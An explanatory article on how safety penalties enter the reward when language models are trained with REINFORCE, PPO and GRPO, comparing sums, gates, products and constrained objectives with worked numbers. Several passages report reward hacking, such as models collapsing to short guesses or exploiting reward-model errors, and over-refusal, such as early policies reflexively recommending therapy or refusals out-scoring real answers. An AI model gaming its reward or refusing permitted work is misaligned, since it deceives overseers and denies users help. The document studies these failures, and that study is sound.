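# Safety and ethics terms in the reward when language models are trained with policy gradients

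## How a reward changes what a language model writes

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining, the first stage of its development, fits those probabilities to a huge collection of human writing, so the model also learns the faults of that writing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists offensiveness, social bias, harmfulness and dishonesty among them. Developers then correct the model in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more probable. Developers who want less harmful output can subtract points from the reward for harmful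 content, such as a slur or someone's private address.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over complete answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The score for an answer often has several parts. The task reward measures how well the answer does what the prompt asked. A safety term is any part that penalises harm or rewards avoiding it. Harm here includes toxic language, breaches of privacy and unethical conduct. Policy gradient methods are the most commonly used algorithms, according to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026). They sample answers, score them and shift probability towards those that score above average.

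### One turn of the loop

Suppose the training program draws this prompt from a dataset: "Do people really use only ten per cent of their brains?" The policy writes two answers. One is accurate and thorough but calls the user an idiot. The other is accurate and polite but slightly less thorough. A scorer that measures only accuracy and completeness gives the rude answer 1.0 and the polite one 0.8.

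The average is 0.9, so the rude answer has an advantage (its score minus the baseline expected for its prompt) of +0.1, and the polite answer has an advantage of −0.1. The update then adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the rude answer slightly more likely and the polite one slightly less likely. The program repeats this with other prompts many thousands of times.

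The plainest version of this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it for whole answers, which in slightly simpler notation gives:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

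Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward, $R$ for the score and $b$ for the baseline. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The bracket in front of it is the advantage, which determines how far the parameters move and whether they move along that direction or against it. As in the example, Ackermann and colleagues use the average score of the answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

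The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier, so training doesn't require its derivative. The expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)R(x,y)$ over all answers, and only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is an average over the policy's own answers, which the program can estimate by sampling. Since the reward's derivative isn't needed, a developer can add almost any term that returns a number, from a word-list check to another language model's rating.

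A safety penalty that falls equally on every answer to a prompt does nothing, because subtracting the baseline cancels it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers. The subtraction is used to reduce the noise that comes from judging by a few samples. If both answers about the brain had been equally rude, a penalty for rudeness would have lowered both scores and their average by the same amount, leaving the update unchanged.

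### What PPO and GRPO add

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) presents the modern algorithms as REINFORCE plus a penalty for diverging from the base model, estimated advantages, and clipped weights that let the trainer reuse a batch of answers.

The clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. Sampling is expensive, so a trainer would like several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the answers come from a policy that is already out of date, and further steps on them can be destructively large. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the batch was fresh, and maximises

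$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative one brings none once its probability has fallen by 20%. Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39. PPO also needs a value model, a further network that predicts the expected score and so supplies the baseline, and for language models this network is usually about as large as the policy.

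Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does away with the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics, with 64 sampled answers to each question. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but computes the advantage of answer $i$ from its group alone:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

When the answers in a group differ only in rudeness, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages depend on the order of the scores and not on the size of a toxicity penalty. For example, if two rude answers score 1.0 and two polite ones score 0.8, the advantages are +1 for the rude pair and −1 for the polite pair. Subtracting 0.3 from the rude answers for toxicity changes the advantages to −1 for the rude pair and +1 for the polite pair, and subtracting 3.0 gives the same result. The size of the penalty matters again once the answers vary in other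 ways. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

### Where the numbers come from

Four kinds of scorer supply the reward terms:

- A classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as toxic speech.
- A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people, or another AI system, would prefer.
- A set of rules checks something definite, for instance whether the final number in a maths answer matches the key.
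- A language model acting as judge reads the criteria and the answer, and writes a verdict.

The reward model needs a little more explanation, since much of the mathematics in this field grew up around it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. The trainer then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of that pick depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

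$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The network is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number.

On this scale, the gap of 0.2 between the rude answer and the polite one is small, equivalent to annotators preferring the rude answer 55% of the time. Human preferences are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model reflects harm only to the extent that harm affected the annotators' choices, and that effect is mixed with everything else that influenced them.

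### The KL penalty and its solution

Korbak and colleagues point out that if a trainer maximised only the reward, the best possible policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the scorer captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, this collapse shows up as repetition and a loss of fluency. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason not to maximise the reward alone: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. When a policy writes very different text, it can collect reward for answers that nobody would like, which is one form of reward hacking.

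The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

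This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divides by the total $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we can rewrite the objective as $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

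A safety term that subtracts a penalty $c$ from an answer's reward multiplies that answer's weight by $\exp(-c/\beta)$. An infinite penalty would remove the answer without changing the proportions among the others.

### Two answers, worked through

Suppose that, for the question about the brain, the starting model is equally likely to give the rude or the polite answer, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The rude answer earns 1.0 and the polite one 0.8, a gap at which annotators would split only 55 to 45 in favour of the rude answer. Training raises the odds of the rude answer to $\exp(0.2/0.1) = e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, so the trained policy gives it 88% of the time.

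If a toxicity penalty subtracts 0.3 from the rude answer's reward, that reward falls to 0.7, against 0.8 for the other answer. The odds of the rude answer are then $e^{-1}$, so its probability after training is 27%. The penalty is less than a third of the task reward, but it cuts the odds of rudeness by a factor of $e^3$, about 20.

How much such a term does depends on $\beta$. The same rewards give these results at other settings:

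| $\beta$ | Rude answer, task reward only | Rude answer, 0.3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.04 | 99.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A reader can infer very little about a penalty's effect from its weight without also knowing $\beta$. The penalty hardly affects what the model writes at $\beta = 1$, but changes nearly all of it at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common choice. At that setting, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

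A low $\beta$ helps a penalty only when the penalty exceeds the rude answer's advantage on the task, because a low $\beta$ magnifies whatever gap in reward is left after the subtraction. If the trainer takes only 0.1 off the rude answer, that answer still leads by 0.1, and its probability ends at 73% with $\beta = 0.1$ and above 99.99% with $\beta = 0.01$.

The result also depends on the starting model. If the rude answer had started at a probability of 1% instead of 50%, training on the task reward alone would have raised it to about 7%, while adding the penalty would have reduced it to 0.4%.

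Real training only approximates these figures. It samples a few answers from the policy, scores them and updates the policy. Nobody computes the solution by listing every possible answer, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A harmful answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts will be missing from more than 99% of groups of 64 answers, and a penalty cannot act on an answer that the policy did not write. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which changes their scale relative to $\beta$ from one prompt to the next.

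Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. Lambert reports that it has become less common as training has shifted toward reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues cite recent models trained without it on tasks scored by rules, but warn that omitting it makes reward hacking more likely when the scorer is a reward model or a judge. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal solution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could produce. A safety term then affects that solution only if it changes which answers score highest.

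### Why the task reward leaves harm alone

GX-Chen and colleagues study the loss of variety in trained models, but one of their results bears directly on the case for safety terms. They prove that if two answers earn the same reward, the ideal solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Suppose a checker awards 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one, and the starting model writes a correct and civil answer 18% of the time, a correct answer with a slur in it 2% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Training that eliminates the wrong answers while keeping the same nine-to-one ratio among correct ones will leave 90% civil answers and 10% with slurs. Correct answers with slurs will then be five times as frequent as before. Whether slurs as a whole become more common depends on how many of the wrong answers contained them, which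 the checker does not affect. The KL penalty does not remove the slurs either, because it does not penalize a policy for writing them at the starting model's rate.

The problem gets worse when harm and task performance go together, as they did in the example of the brain. Full instructions for opening a lock answer the request better than half of them, whoever owns the lock, so a scorer that measures only completeness will push the policy towards the full version whenever the two appear side by side.

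## Adding, gating and multiplying reward terms

A policy-gradient algorithm needs a single number for each answer. If one scorer rates how well an answer does the task and another rates how safe it is, the developer has to combine the two ratings. The rule for combining them can decide whether training favours a dangerous answer, a careful one or a refusal.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. This is a dual-use request, meaning one that has both legitimate and harmful uses and leaves the user's intent unclear. The policy writes four answers:

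- a dangerous full answer, with instructions for filling a room with the gas
- a detailed borderline answer about the reactions, including a few facts that would help a poisoner
- a safe partial answer, with a list of products to keep apart and advice for anyone who has breathed the fumes
- a bare refusal, one sentence long

For each answer, the table gives a helpfulness score $h$, a safety score $s$, and the reward under several rules. The highest reward in each row is in bold.

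| | Dangerous full answer | Detailed borderline answer | Safe partial answer | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, $h$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Safety, $s$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum, $h + 0.5s$ | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sum, $h + s$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | **1.6** | 1.1 |
| Switch: $s$ if $s < 0.15$, otherwise $h$ | 0 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Product, $h \times s$ | 0 | 0.54 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
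| Strict gate: $h$ if $s = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.6** | 0.1 |

### One reward model for both goals

A developer can avoid writing a formula to combine reward terms by training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). To produce the helpfulness data, crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

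With this method, the relative importance of the two goals depends on the mix of training data. Bai and colleagues varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained at either extreme did much worse than chance on the other kind of comparison. Those trained on mixtures did well on both kinds, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

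Even with the mixed reward model, many early policies in reinforcement learning recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in difficulty, since replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful prompt is easy to learn and probably earns a very good score, while being helpful takes skill. Because crowdworkers had picked out the worse reply, the data also contained little information about excellent replies to harmful requests. Among the four answers, the reward model therefore had little basis for scoring the safe partial answer above the bare refusal. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

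Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data, using small language models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. A third of the models learned from helpfulness comparisons only, a third from harmlessness comparisons only and a third from both. One test used harmless requests that look dangerous, for which a reward model should score a real answer above a refusal. The harmlessness-only models got 6% of these right, the helpfulness-only models 91% and the mixed models 64%. On dangerous requests, for which the refusal should score higher, the figures were 96%, 0.2% and 42%.

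Tanwar and Atanasova measure the damage from mixing by retention, the share of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one of the two specialised models got right. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. These figures overstate the damage because the specialised models often err in opposite directions. Between them they get most items right, and no single model could be expected to match that. Averaging the accuracies in the paper shows a smaller loss, nearly all of it on harmlessness tests. The mixed models scored about 61% on those tests, against 71% for the harmlessness-only models, and about 50% on helpfulness tests, against 51% for the helpfulness-only models.

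The study also found some evidence about the cause. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, copying from one model tended to move accuracy in the opposite direction to copying from the other, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. This pattern hardly appeared on helpfulness tests. Given Bai and colleagues' findings about model size, the conflict may well be weaker in the much larger reward models that AI companies use.

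Even when a mixed model ranked two answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialised model's. At a given KL weight $\beta$, a smaller gap in reward gives a weaker training signal, although GRPO would restore the signal's strength by dividing by the standard deviation.

### Switching between two scores

Bai and colleagues suspected that their mixed model first worked out which kind of request it was dealing with and then scored the reply accordingly. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models of that year, made this step explicit. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and used one score or the other:

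$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged on Meta's own test set were unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 55% of all the unsafe answers (its recall). An unsafe answer that it missed received its full helpfulness score if the prompt had no tag.

On an untagged prompt, safety makes no difference above the threshold, which is why the borderline answer wins in the table. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness does not affect the reward, so the safe partial answer and the bare refusal tie at 1.0 and training does not favour the more useful one. The switch can also produce odd rankings because one answer may be scored on safety and another on helpfulness. For example, a flagged answer with $s = 0.14$ receives 0.14, more than the 0.1 that the bare refusal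 receives for its helpfulness.

Before using the result, Meta applied the logit function, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, which stretched out scores near 0 and 1, and then standardised the scores, a step known as whitening. According to *Llama 2*, this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose weight was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

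### Weighted sums

The most familiar rule is $R = h + ws$, where the developer picks the weight $w$. At $w = 0.5$, the borderline answer scores highest, and the dangerous answer scores higher than the refusal. The dangerous answer also scores slightly above the group's average of 0.975, so it has a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding other terms to a correctness reward can cause the opposite error, giving a correct answer a negative advantage.

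At $w = 1$ the safe partial answer comes first and the dangerous one last. The order depends on where the weight falls:

- Below about 0.17, the dangerous answer wins.
- From there to 0.75, the borderline answer wins.
- Above 0.75, the safe partial answer wins, but the dangerous answer still beats the refusal until the weight reaches 0.9.
- Above 2, the refusal beats the borderline answer as well.

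These thresholds come from the scores of the four answers, and another prompt would have different ones. A developer usually sets one weight for the whole training run, unless an algorithm adjusts it.

A weighted sum can also reward refusing a hard question more than attempting it. Suppose the task and safety scores are each either 0 or 1, and the safety score has weight $w$. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and is safe with probability $q$, its average reward is $p + wq$. A refusal fails the task but is always safe, so its reward is $w$. Refusing therefore gets a higher average reward whenever $p < w(1-q)$. With $w = 1$ and $q = 0.6$, this holds for any question the policy answers correctly less than 40% of the time. Making a question harder lowers $p$, which favours refusal even if $q$ stays the same.

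In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a result about two rewards, one easier to earn than the other, in a simplified model with three possible actions. If a rule treats both rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one, GRPO's average update eventually favours the action that earns the easier reward, whatever the starting policy. They also trained language models on mathematics with a second reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Like refusal, a short answer earns points more easily than a correct solution does, although the length reward is not a safety term.

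Models were scored on the share of problems they solved at least once in four attempts. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.634 when trained on correctness alone. When rewards for correctness and brevity were added equally, it scored 0.220, and its answers were bare guesses averaging nine tokens. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 made no real difference (0.213). In another test, the second reward was a deliberate flaw, a bonus for any negative final answer. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights, the 4-billion-parameter model still scored 0.616, but a smaller model fell to 0.040.

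GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one reason a small weight offers so little protection. When every answer in a group fails the task, the totals can only be 0 or $w$, so after the division the easy reward has the same effect whether it is worth 1 point or 0.01. A safety term with a tiny weight can therefore dominate training on questions the policy cannot yet answer.

### Products and logarithms

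Multiplying the scores removes some of these problems. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer within safety limits using the reward $R = h \times s$, where $h$ is the helpfulness score and $s$ is the safety score. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however useful it would be. A bare refusal gets little because $h$ is low. The helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives, so a policy can still get a good reward when a direct answer would be unsafe.

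For the four answers, the product gives nearly the same result as the sum at weight 1. A little algebra explains why:

$$hs = (h + s - 1) + (1-h)(1-s)$$

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the advantages, so the two rules differ only by the last term. That term is zero for any answer with a perfect score on either scale, which includes the dangerous answer, the safe partial answer and the refusal. It is only 0.04 for the borderline answer.

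The sum and the product treat answers differently when one is poor on both counts. The sum gives the dangerous full answer, at (1.0, 0), more reward than a vague and useless answer to the same request, at (0.3, 0). In a group made up of these two answers, training on the sum would therefore make the policy more competent at giving dangerous answers. The product gives both answers zero. It also removes the guaranteed reward for refusing, since a refusal with $h = 0$ earns nothing, while an attempt has some chance of being both correct and safe.

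A related method takes logarithms first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from two Bradley–Terry reward models, $r_1$ for helpfulness and $r_2$ for harmlessness. For each they choose a reference score that counts as good enough, and they define the combined reward as

$$u = \ln \sigma(r_1 - r_1^{\text{ref}}) + \ln \sigma(r_2 - r_2^{\text{ref}})$$

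Each $\sigma$ term is the probability that annotators would prefer the answer over the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If judgements of the two qualities are independent for any given answer, $u$ is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, while the other has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Adding the raw scores gives a tie, because on the raw scale the gain from 90% to 99% is large enough to offset the drop from 90% to 45%. With the transformation and $\beta = 1$, training makes the balanced answer about 1.8 times as likely as the other, if the two were equally likely before training. The transformation also reduces the incentive to improve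 answers that are already good. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on a single quality multiplies an answer's odds by 10 with raw scores, but only by 1.01 after the transformation.

When there is a KL penalty, using the product as the reward gives quite different results from using its logarithm, because the ideal policy depends on the exponential of the reward. Suppose all four answers about cleaning products start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and $h$ and $s$ are the probabilities in Wang and colleagues' formula. With the plain product, the dangerous answer still has a probability of 18%. With the logarithm, its probability falls to zero, and the safe partial answer and the borderline answer have probabilities of 48% and 44%.

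Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's data. They compared their method with the best of nine weighted sums, counting an answer as a win if a separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better at every strength of KL penalty, with the largest gains when the penalty was weak and the policy could move far from the starting model. When they trained for a single quality, the transformed reward also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The transformation depends on well-chosen reference scores. Using the log-sigmoid with one fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than using the untransformed rewards. The reference scores also act as implicit weights, because a low reference for one quality is easy to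 beat and shifts the training towards the other.

### Gates

A gate awards the task score only if the answer passes a safety check. Gates suit harms that hardly come in degrees, such as revealing someone's home address. For harms that do come in degrees, the ranking of answers can depend heavily on the threshold. The strict gate in the table gives the borderline answer the same zero as the dangerous one. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the borderline answer earns 0.9 and ranks first. A small error in the safety score can likewise move an answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

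*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) uses a soft gate. It averages the scores for ordinary qualities but sharply reduces the whole reward when the score for any essential quality, such as factual consistency, is close to zero. The stated reason is that a plain sum lets a policy collect easy points, for example for length, at the expense of the essential requirements.

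Li and colleagues propose a gate that works the other way round. It makes the easier reward conditional on the main one:

$$R = R_{\text{main}} \times \frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{extra}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

An answer that misses the main goal earns nothing. One that meets only the main goal earns $1/(1+\lambda)$, and one that meets both earns 1. With correctness as the main reward and $\lambda = 1$, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.581 on the mathematics test, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The partial credit seems to matter. Li and colleagues also tried taking the smaller of the two rewards, which is the same as multiplying them when scores are 0 or 1. That model collapsed to nine-token guesses, as it had with the sum. Under that rule, a long correct solution earned nothing, while a guess earned the full reward on the occasions it was right.

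A developer who wants safety to come first would have to make $s$ the main reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the four answers would then score 0, 0.57, 0.8 and 0.55. The safe partial answer scores highest, but the refusal is also above the average of 0.48, so training would make refusals more common. Raising $\lambda$ brings the rule closer to the plain product and removes that effect. If helpfulness were the main reward instead, the dangerous answer would score 0.5 and the refusal 0.1.

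### Scores with different spreads

In a summed reward, each score's influence also depends on how much it varies between answers to the same prompt, because only those differences affect the advantages. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for GRPO with large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between the advantage and any one reward equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. The safety score can easily be the one that varies less, since nearly every answer to most ordinary prompts is harmless.

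Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when training a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured translation quality and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. Under GRPO, the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One output was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A language model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 36% of the time.

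Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the score of answer $i$ on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. With equal weights, this raised the win rate in the Japanese experiment to 69%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA reached the same formula from a different starting point in *GDPO*. They consider groups of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, say for correctness and safety. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, so the better answer meets one goal. In another they are 0 and 2, so it meets both. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the population standard deviation that would give −1 and +1.) When each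 reward is normalised separately, the second group gets −1.41 and +1.41, so meeting both goals counts for more. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

GDPO can distinguish many groups of answers that GRPO treats as identical, and *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves this more generally. But at equal weights it fails on an example from Liu and colleagues, in which three answers score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. They state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but its advantages would also be zero, because the second reward is one minus the first and the two normalised scores cancel. If the rewards were helpfulness and safety, the group would be two dangerous answers and a refusal, and neither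 method would favour either kind.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three tasks. One was tool calling, where a model has to send correctly formatted requests to other software. Averaged over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the format was correct 0% of the time.

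On mathematics, the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult competition, for three models:

| | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

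GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Gating the length reward, so that the model earned it only for correct answers, worked better. With this gate, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 57.7%, above where it had started, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. GDPO again did slightly better on programming problems, where a third reward was added for code that ran without errors. On one set of contest problems, it matched GRPO's pass rate of 65.6%, and 2.5% of its programs produced errors, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

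None of these tests included a safety term, and there are reasons to be careful about using the method with one. For the four answers, separate normalisation with equal weights gives the dangerous answer an advantage of −0.59 and the refusal −0.72, whereas the plain sum at weight 1 ranked the refusal higher. Safety varied more than helpfulness in this group, so it had more influence on the plain sum, and normalising removed that extra influence. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, raises the same objection. With safety as one of five normalised rewards, a conversation that scores 8 for reaching its goal but includes a safety violation can have a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

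Normalising also discards information about severity. If all the safety scores in a group lie between 0.98 and 0.99, the differences are probably noise, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them as large as the difference between a recipe for poison and a refusal. The penalty for a violation also depends on how rare violations are in the group. In a group of 16, a single unsafe answer gets a safety advantage of −3.9, but if 15 answers are unsafe, each gets only −0.26.

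### When every answer fails

If no answer in a group passes the gate, all of them receive the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Lowering that score from 0 to −100 would not help, because the answers would still all score the same. The standard deviation is also zero, and *GDEPO* has to exclude this case from its proof.

This happens most often on prompts where the policy has the highest violation rate. If 95% of its answers to a prompt are violations, all eight answers in a group will fail 66% of the time, and at 99% they will all fail 92% of the time. Sampling 64 answers reduces these figures to 4% and 53%, but takes eight times as much compute. The product has the same weakness whenever every answer in the group has $s = 0$.

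A safety score with several levels gives the policy something to learn from even when every answer is bad. Suppose one answer has $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.01$, and another has $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.05$. A gate scores both as zero. The sum at weight 1 gives 0.91 and 0.55, which would push the policy towards the worse violation. The product gives 0.009 and 0.025, so training correctly favours the second answer. Without GRPO's division, the gap between the products is too small to have much effect, but the gap between their logarithms is about 1.0. This requires a scorer that can tell a very bad answer from a slightly less bad one, which is hard for a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe.

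Developers can also make sure the policy writes some acceptable answers before reinforcement learning begins. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI trained its models on examples of direct answers, safe partial answers and refusals with alternatives before applying the product reward.

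## Safety as a constraint with an adjustable weight

A developer who adds a safety score to the reward has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. It may be easier to decide how much harm is acceptable. The training program can then make answers as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below that limit. It adjusts the weight on safety automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it once the policy complies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its objective is still the usual starting point, for instance in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

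### A cost scale with a meaningful zero

The method needs two scorers, a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit so that it applied to every answer, requiring $C(x,y) \le 0$ for any prompt $x$ and any answer $y$ the policy might write. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, because it only ever sees a sample of the answers. They therefore settled for a limit $\tau$ on the average:

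$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau$$

A limit of zero is useful only if zero has a fixed meaning on the cost scale. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, because its loss depends only on differences between scores and would stay the same if every score rose by 100. Dai and colleagues therefore collected safety labels as well as comparisons. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions raised agreement between workers from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

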